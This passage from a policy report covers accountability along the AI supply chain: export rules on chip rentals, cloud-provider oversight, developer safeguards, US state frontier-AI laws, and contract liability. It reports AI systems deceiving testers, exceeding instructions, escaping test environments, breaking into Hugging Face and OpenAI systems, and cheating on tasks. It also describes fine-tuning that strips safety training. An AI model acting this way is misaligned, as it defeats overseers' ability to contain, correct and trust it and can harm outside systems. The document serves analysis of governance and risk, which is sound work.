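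American investigators worried that Megaspeed was sending the chips themselves to China, which would have been illegal whatever the rules on renting. They opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list the next month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

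On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies to the Entity List, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing.

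In November, the *Straits Times* visited the registered address of Swiftdata, Megaspeed's parent company, and found an interior design firm there. A supplier that made the same visit before each large delivery would have a fair chance of noticing a warning sign like this without hiring an investigator.

### How the remote-access rule works

Until November 2026, US export rules restricted selling advanced chips abroad but not renting them out through the cloud. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that the rules did not cover providing cloud computing. The hardware stayed in place while the customer used it remotely. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy an H100 chip could therefore rent a thousand of them in Malaysia without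 a licence.

The interim rule that took effect on 19 November narrows this view without wholly abandoning it. Formally, it attaches the licence duty to the movement and use of the chips and leaves renting itself alone:

1. A company exports a controlled AI chip, sends it on from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
2. It knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
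3. It then needs a licence, wherever in the world the data centre is.
4. A later change of use counts too. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve local hospitals and then rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider can't protect itself by choosing not to ask who owns its customer.

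Computing power is significant when its total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table lists the TPPs of other chips, calculated the same way.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach the limit |
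|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI300X | 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Google TPU (Ironwood) | 36,900 | 325 |

The limit is low for a company that trains the largest models, but it still allows substantial training runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's peak speed. That run would take about five months on 760 such chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take those chips more than ten years.

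According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a customer's total across "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider rents a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total is 900 chips and the provider needs a licence. If the sites run separately, each is well below the limit.

The customer could also rent 300 chips from each of three unrelated providers, and none of them would see the total. This would work poorly for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but well for answering users' questions. It is unclear how to count several Chinese customers in one data centre. Wiley describes computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and lists how to add up the total among the points on which industry should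 comment.

Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue or "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a neocloud, which can replace a customer more easily than its supply of new chips. But the Bureau will have trouble punishing anyone for past rentals that its own opinions had allowed. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

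The market reacted quickly. By 5 December, customers or providers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and keep using foreign data centres to run them. They may have plenty of hardware for training at home, since the firm also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached China. The rule does not affect those chips.

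Nvidia had begun to press its cloud customers before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that overseas partners faced a quota of at least 51% non-Chinese business. A week later, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had warned them that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. The quota is much looser than the rule, because a large neocloud could meet it while renting 49% of its capacity to Chinese customers, which would be far more than 12,000,000 TPP.

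The rule seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States, since selling a chip to a data centre in Virginia is not an export. If so, a Chinese company could still rent computing power there. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer, because it applied to American providers' foreign customers wherever the servers were.

Much now depends on the officials who decide on licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. TechSpot quotes Chris McGuire, the former official cited earlier on Huawei's chips, as saying that the Commerce Department had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". If he is right, the department that will judge licence applications did not want the rule.

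### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, though no law required it to. The previous month the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

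In May 2025, before the newspaper report, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the military had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own computers. After the report, it hired an outside law firm for a second review. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the reviewers did not read any of the customer's content. They used Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and staff messages, which supported parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it disabled the subscriptions involved. Smith thanked the *Guardian* for information that Microsoft's privacy commitments had prevented it from obtaining itself.

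The harm was a use risk, and Microsoft discovered it only because people outside the company told journalists. Once it knew what to look for, it could confirm part of the story from its ordinary business records. Microsoft also had a strong reason to act, since the news report caused an international outcry and some of its employees had been protesting for months. A company renting the same amount of storage for a less newsworthy purpose would probably have kept its access.

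The refusal seems to have had a limited effect on the surveillance. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Kraakman's test requires that a gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct whatever alternatives the market offers. Microsoft's refusal fails this test because storage is easy to buy elsewhere. Thousands of connected AI chips are much harder to find at short notice, so refusing to supply them would hurt a customer more.

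### The privacy objection

Companies store their most sensitive information on rented computers. The hospital's cloud provider, for example, holds what patients say about their symptoms. Customers may fear that a provider required to monitor them will read that information or hand it to a government. Foreign governments also worry because the largest providers are American. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to foreign public bodies, and cite the failed EU–US agreement on data transfers as an example of how difficult such disputes can be.

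Their main reply is that the checks need only apply to a few large companies. European privacy law protects people much more than it protects companies, and a record that a developer used 50,000 chips for two months contains nothing about any patient. Providers already hold that record. Heim and colleagues also suggest giving regulators detailed information only when they have a specific need for it, and otherwise giving governments totals without names. Cloud providers have accepted intrusive duties before, such as reporting child sexual abuse material.

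The reply is convincing for large training runs but weaker for ordinary customers that do harm with little computing. A criminal group that rents a few chips for an hour under a false name would fall below any threshold set for the most advanced models. To catch it, a provider would have to check small customers too, and the privacy objection would then apply in full.

The objection also has a commercial form. Google and Amazon rent computing power to developers whose models compete with their own, and the timing and size of a rival's training run are valuable secrets. A legal duty wouldn't give the provider any information that its billing department doesn't already have, but it would give the company a respectable reason to study that information closely. A rule could address this by requiring the staff who do the checks to work separately from those who build the provider's own models.

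### When the customer is too big to refuse

A large provider would lose almost nothing by refusing the small software firm behind the triage chatbot, but a great deal by refusing a leading model developer. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or roughly $280 billion, of the $625 billion of business that its commercial customers had signed up for but not yet received. A provider with that much at stake would be slow to decide that a training run had broken the rules.

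Providers also own stakes in developers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, and both Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. If Microsoft stopped an OpenAI training run and the delay cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, Microsoft would lose about $2.7 billion on its shares as well as the rent. The stake also gives Microsoft some reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin OpenAI, though most of the harm would fall on others.

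Competition authorities in the United States and Britain have examined these partnerships, as Heim and colleagues note. The authorities were worried about market power. For the same reason, outsiders might doubt Google's motives if it cut off Anthropic over a safety breach, even though doing so would lower the value of Google's own investment.

Developers have become less dependent on any one provider. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon as well as Microsoft. A provider that refused a job could expect a competitor to take it eventually, but while chips are scarce, the developer might wait months for enough of them in one place.

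A legal duty on every large provider would ease providers' fear of losing customers to a less careful competitor. It would also let a provider say that the law left it no choice when dealing with a customer it can't risk offending. The remote-access rule works this way for Chinese customers, and it covers neoclouds outside the United States because they need American chips. No comparable rule seems to require American providers to check what their largest domestic customers are training.

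Such a duty would still require a separate provider, and xAI and Google train on their own chips. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing power that a company uses internally, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming it isn't a customer. But a developer that keeps records of its own training run is checking itself, so a regulator would have to inspect it directly.

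## Model developers: testing, monitoring and withholding models

A cloud provider can estimate the size of a training run, but only the developer decides how the model is trained and knows what went into it and how it behaved in tests. The developer therefore has more control over the model's risks than any other firm in the supply chain, although it gives up much of that control if it publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters).

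### What only the developer controls

The developer of the general model behind the hospital's triage chatbot makes its first safety decision when it chooses the training data. Leaving out working attack code or instructions for growing a pathogen reduces the dangerous knowledge the model can pass on. Later, in safety training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, or rewards it for giving them, until it refuses to explain how to make a poison and stops agreeing with patients who play down their chest pain. This mostly changes how the model behaves. The dangerous knowledge often remains, so a cleverly worded request sometimes gets an answer that the model would normally refuse to give.

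Before release, the developer can run tests that its customers can't. It can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, to see what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. It can also search the model's written reasoning for signs of deception, whereas a software firm that builds a chatbot on the model may see only the finished answers.

OpenAI described its procedure on 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a review before OpenAI's employees can use it, and another before the public can. During research, OpenAI keeps its models off the live internet and has teams of them try to break out of their test environment. If one reaches the internet, an automatic system pauses the work. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

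A developer that serves its model online can use software to scan traffic for misuse after release, and can block an answer, close an account or withdraw the model from everyone. Monitoring uses computing power that the developer could otherwise sell or use for training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

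| Control | Model served online | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Yes | Yes, and much of the effect can survive release |
| Safety training | Yes, and the developer can repeat it | Yes, but others can undo it |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding the model | At any time | Only before release |
| Monitoring users | Yes | Only on the developer's own service |
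| Cutting off a user or correcting a fault | Yes | Not for copies that others hold |

Monitoring works badly when the developer doesn't know who its users are. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers used either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. A reseller can pass many buyers' requests through accounts that look legitimate, so the developer sees only the reseller's details. The developer may notice odd traffic and close an account, but the reseller can open another. Stricter identity checks would make that more expensive.

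### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month. It was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

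OpenAI withheld its newest model, which Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what testers had asked without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for that persistence, so the problem came partly from a quality OpenAI was trying to sell.

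The decision shows that a developer can find a model risk and stop it before any customer is exposed. It is weaker evidence that developers will do this without pressure. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were also due at the White House the day after the decision. The delay was short, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

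OpenAI wrote the safety standard for its Astra model and judged whether the model met it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on which abilities need which safeguards. OpenAI then began rewriting the framework. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has a Critical cybersecurity rating. Better safeguards may well justify releasing it, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had improved its rules or loosened them.

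Withholding a model also doesn't prevent harm during development. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, which nobody had told them to attack. No deployer was involved, and withholding the models from release would not have prevented the breach.

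OpenAI responded by slowing training. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, began after monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

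OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In it, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run for the most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear power industries use, although OpenAI accepts that it can't yet make one as rigorous as theirs.

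### After the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model has to get its safety measures right before release, and safety training gives little protection afterwards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) undid the safeguards of an OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so the company could start screening what customers submitted, but nobody can screen what people do to a downloaded copy.

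Knowledge that a model never learned is harder to add later. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and published as open weights in November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

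Hacking may be an unusually hard skill to remove by filtering training data, because a model that writes and repairs software well already knows most of what an attacker needs. Filtering looks more promising for biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. So filtering is probably the most durable safeguard an open-weight developer has, but an attacker with the right documents can get round it.

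### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. They define a large frontier developer as one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates.

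The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out four main duties for large frontier developers, which the other two states largely copy:

1. Publish a framework that explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, reduces it and protects its weights from theft, and then follow it.
2. Publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments and their results.
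3. Report critical safety incidents to the state.
4. Send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its own models internally.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Statement filed with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
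| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The laws cover only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The triage chatbot could give hundreds of patients bad advice without doing any of these things.

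Even alarming events may not be reportable under California's law. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt. Deception counts only if the model uses it to get round its developer's monitoring, this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the law didn't require a report. Legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

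None of the three laws lets a state stop a release because a model is dangerous. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, which leaves out the ban. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) bars large developers from operating in the state without filing a statement, but the statement mainly lists a developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

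Illinois adds the most, because it requires an outside auditor to check the developer's work. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

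*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the auditors will test each company against its own standards. A developer that promises little will pass its audit easily, while one that promises a lot risks a fine for falling short, which gives careful companies a reason to keep their binding promises vague. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers what California's law and the EU's code of practice ask for, and a separate Preparedness Framework, which covers its wider practice, including where it goes beyond the law. OpenAI's explanation, that its own definitions of risk don't match the legal ones, is reasonable, but the arrangement could let it revise its more ambitious promises with less legal risk.

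### How much the fines matter

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, or about 17 hours of sales. The share is far smaller for the companies that lawmakers had in mind. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes and $3 million in under 80 minutes.

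Suppose a developer's framework promises a three-week test before each release, and skipping it would bring in $60 million of revenue earlier than planned. The developer would come out well ahead even if it were certain to be fined. Legislators first proposed higher fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that New York cut its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and California also started at $10 million. Even a $30 million fine would have been only half of what this developer stood to gain. Lawyers at Bond, Schoeneck & King call the final amounts in New York "modest" and say the governor pressed for lower penalties.

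The laws therefore depend mostly on publicity. A developer that breaks its published framework risks a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general, and California and Illinois protect employees who report the breach. The laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't safely exaggerate its precautions.

The state laws are also politically vulnerable. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that New York's act passed despite a White House order that seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. If the laws survive, three states may be enough to set rules for developers nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws have created a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere.

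### Careful developers in a race

Business customers give developers a commercial reason to fix the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. A software firm whose agent lies to it, or opens applications without permission, suffers the damage itself and will look for another supplier. Developers may suffer too, as OpenAI did when its models damaged its research systems. Buyers have much less reason to pay for protecting outsiders from misuse. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material is therefore more surprising than OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra, although Moonshot gave up little on that test.

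Buyers also need a way to compare models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Qian and colleagues' game suggests that customers gain from comparisons like this. But some developers were selling models that cheated in more than half of runs, and 25 scenarios can't show how a model will behave in every job.

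The Illinois audits may also help buyers. In *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Shumaker expects the law to reshape vendor contracts and the checks companies make before they buy. A hospital could ask for the audit summary even though the law places no duty on the hospital.

EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. If the order slowed training, it could cost OpenAI much more than a fine.

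A developer that delays a release may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of its framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The clause is understandable for a single company, but if every developer adopted it, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

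OpenAI now asks for government measures that would "shift incentives" and help pace the most advanced development. Firms in Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model would want the same. The state laws are only a partial answer because they require developers to publish their standards and follow them but don't set a minimum level of safety.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that no one can make a model safe by working on the model alone. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or document. The email itself is ordinary text that might remind an employee of a deadline and ask her to open a document. The harm is in the document, which the model never receives, so a model that refused to write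 all such emails would also refuse a great deal of normal office work.

They conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers. They also want outside experts to lead the search for dangerous abilities, mostly to warn others early enough to prepare.

The argument fits the triage chatbot quite well. "Rest at home and drink plenty of water" is good advice for a patient with a cold but could kill one who is having a heart attack. The developer can't make that sentence safe, so the software firm and the hospital have to make sure the right patients receive it.

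The counterargument is that a model's risks carry over into every product built on it, and no deployer can retrain the model from scratch to remove them. Defences outside the model don't always exist either. For example, no email filter would stop someone who used a model's expert help with a pathogen.

Evidence since 2024 supports each side on different points. Gray Swan gave its agents the same scenarios, and their cheating rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%. If behaviour depended mostly on the setting, the rates would have been much closer together. GPT-6.1 Astra's deception also appeared in OpenAI's own tests, before any deployer had built anything with the model. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about people who misuse chatbots, and their argument is weaker for agents that do harmful things nobody asked for.

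They look largely right about misuse. The British cyber agency found that the AI-assisted attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. OpenAI now wants governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. The Hugging Face break-in also partly supports their view. The models' behaviour was at fault, but so was the test environment, which failed to contain them. OpenAI has since worked on both.

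### How far the rules reach

Rules for a few large American developers can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but they can't prevent it while capable open-weight models follow some months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reports that by 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index. Suppose the gap is six months. If every large American developer began guarding a new hacking ability in January, anyone might be able to download a model with that ability in July.

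The value of those months depends on what defenders can do with them. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which companies can use advanced AI to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. That seems plausible for hacking, where a fix can take days. Preparing for a new pathogen could take years, so a six-month delay would help much less.

The state laws don't exempt open-weight developers, since publishing a model for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. New York's act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. But a foreign developer would have to pass both thresholds, and a state attorney general would then have to collect a fine from a company with few American assets. The laws appear not to cover anyone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model, because that takes a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations.

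California's legislature anticipated part of this gap. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. American officials could most easily enforce safety rules on a foreign open-weight model through the companies that host it on servers in the United States. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's act doesn't treat companies that only host other developers' models as frontier developers.

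## Deployers, contracts and liability

The state laws on frontier developers cover only catastrophes, so they would not help a patient who had a heart attack at home after the triage chatbot told her to rest. She would complain to the hospital, the only organisation in the chain she has dealt with, and the hospital would have to explain the behaviour of a model it can't inspect.

### What deployers know and can't repair

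BSA, a trade association for business software companies, notes in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that the company using an AI product knows whether people use it as intended, hears their complaints and decides how much human oversight to add, but usually has no direct insight into how the developer trained the model.

If the hospital notices that the chatbot underrates chest pain in women, it can have a nurse check those conversations or switch the chatbot off. The software firm can rewrite the chatbot's instructions or send any conversation that mentions chest pain straight to a nurse. Neither can repair the model, and the developer may replace it next month with a version that makes different mistakes.

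Fine-tuning can correct some faults, but it can also reduce accuracy. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. They first trained base models to meet a fairness requirement, with varying strictness, and then fine-tuned them to meet a separate one. Fine-tuning could undo the original developer's choice, but the stricter that choice had been, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost for a given level of fairness. Classifying bird photographs is very different from triage, so the experiment mainly shows that a software firm can override a developer's decision and still lose performance elsewhere because of it.

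Deployers get no warning of some risks. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suppliers probably keep quiet about risks to protect commercial confidentiality, or don't realise they have created any. Other risks appear only when two firms' components interact, so nobody could have warned the deployer.

### How explanations lose accuracy along a chain

Even a supplier that shares what it knows may mislead its customer. Hopkins and colleagues studied this with the example of an employer that must explain why its software rejected a job applicant. The software relies on other firms' services, for instance to read CVs. The employer can examine only its own model, so it has to combine its explanation with those from its suppliers.

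Each explanation in the study lists how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. To combine two explanations, the employer multiplies the effects. If an extra year of experience raises the CV reader's score by 0.5, and each point of that score raises the hiring score by 0.4, then a year of experience adds 0.2 to the hiring score. If both firms overestimate their effect by 20%, the employer gets 0.288, which is 44% too high. If five firms made the same error, the result would be about two and a half times the correct value.

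Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, but Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected error can still grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, they also compared the combined explanations with ones from an observer who could see every model. The two disagreed more as the chain got longer and wider. To reverse a rejection, an applicant would have had to change more by following the combined explanation than by following the direct one.

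The networks were tiny, and large language models are harder to explain, even for the firm that made them. The employer could avoid the problem by testing its suppliers' models directly, but this can take thousands of queries per decision and would multiply its costs. A law requiring the hospital to explain the chatbot's advice would therefore also need to require accurate explanations from the developer and the software firm.

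### How contracts move the loss

Much of what happens after an accident depends on contracts. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 and usage policies of January 2024, both since revised, contained the four usual kinds of clause.

| Clause | OpenAI's terms | Effect on the triage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | No tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional | Unreviewed night-time advice breaks the contract |
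| Disclaimer | No promise that the output is accurate | Wrong advice alone gives the software firm no claim |
| Liability cap | Each side owes at most what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions that include indemnities | The developer's liability is tiny compared with a serious injury |
| Indemnity | OpenAI covers claims that its service infringes intellectual property; the customer covers claims about its own application | If the patient sues the developer, the developer can send the bill to the software firm |

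Suppose the patient's injury costs €2 million and the hospital pays her in full. The hospital pays the software firm €80,000 a year, and the software firm pays the developer €15,000 a year. If both contracts cap liability at a year's fees, the hospital can recover at most €80,000 from the software firm, which can recover at most €15,000 from the developer. The developer bears less than 1% of the loss even if its model was entirely to blame. Under terms like these, the assumption in Tsoy's game that only deployers pay for accidents is nearly true.

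The law firm A&O Shearman calls a company in the software firm's position the "squeezed middle" in *AI and accountability* (2025). The company's customers may demand strong guarantees that it can't obtain from the model provider. A hospital could negotiate, but a small software firm mostly has to accept a large developer's standard terms.

Large companies can also push losses onto their own customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

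A usage policy does less for safety than its wording suggests, because the developer would rarely detect a breach. If the policy requires a nurse to read the conversations, for example, the developer can't tell whether one does. The policy is more useful to the developer after an accident, as evidence that the customer broke the rules.

Contracts bind only the firms that sign them, and the patient signed nothing with the developer. A deployer also can't easily disown what its chatbot tells the public. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected both arguments, held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay about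 C$812. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

### Should each firm answer only for its own role?

BSA wants the law to give each firm duties that fit its role. A developer would describe problems with the design and training of its model, and the company using the model would handle oversight, complaints and the conditions in which it is used. BSA argues that this protects customers better, because the firm best placed to find a risk has to deal with it, and no firm has duties it cannot carry out. It points to privacy law, which already distinguishes companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it on instruction.

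Much of this is right. Making the hospital responsible for the model's training data would achieve little, as would making the developer responsible for how the hospital's night staff use the model. But BSA's members include large developers and cloud companies, which would benefit from a narrow description of their role.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* is by researchers at Queen Mary University of London who received funding from Microsoft, a BSA member. They were not replying to BSA, but they agree that no single firm should carry the whole burden, since none sees the whole chain. They also show why dividing roles neatly can leave gaps. If a fault arises from how the developer's model reacts to the software firm's instructions, each firm can show that it did its own job properly. The researchers would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible and also hold others responsible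 according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

A firm's knowledge also depends partly on what the law requires it to find out. BSA says that developers generally lack information about how other companies use their models, but a developer that serves its model online could read every triage conversation. If its duties covered only what it already knew, that would discourage it from looking, much as the Prodigy ruling discouraged screening.

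### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, but it uses the word "deployer" more narrowly than this report has so far. In the Act, a provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The developer is therefore the provider of the general model, the software firm is the provider of the chatbot, and only the hospital is a deployer.

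Model providers must tell firms that build on their models what the model is for, how to integrate it, and what kind of data they used for training and testing. Reed and colleagues at Queen Mary point out that this information is generic. A provider must document known biases, but it doesn't have to work out how those biases would affect a bank in Frankfurt or, by the same reasoning, a hospital.

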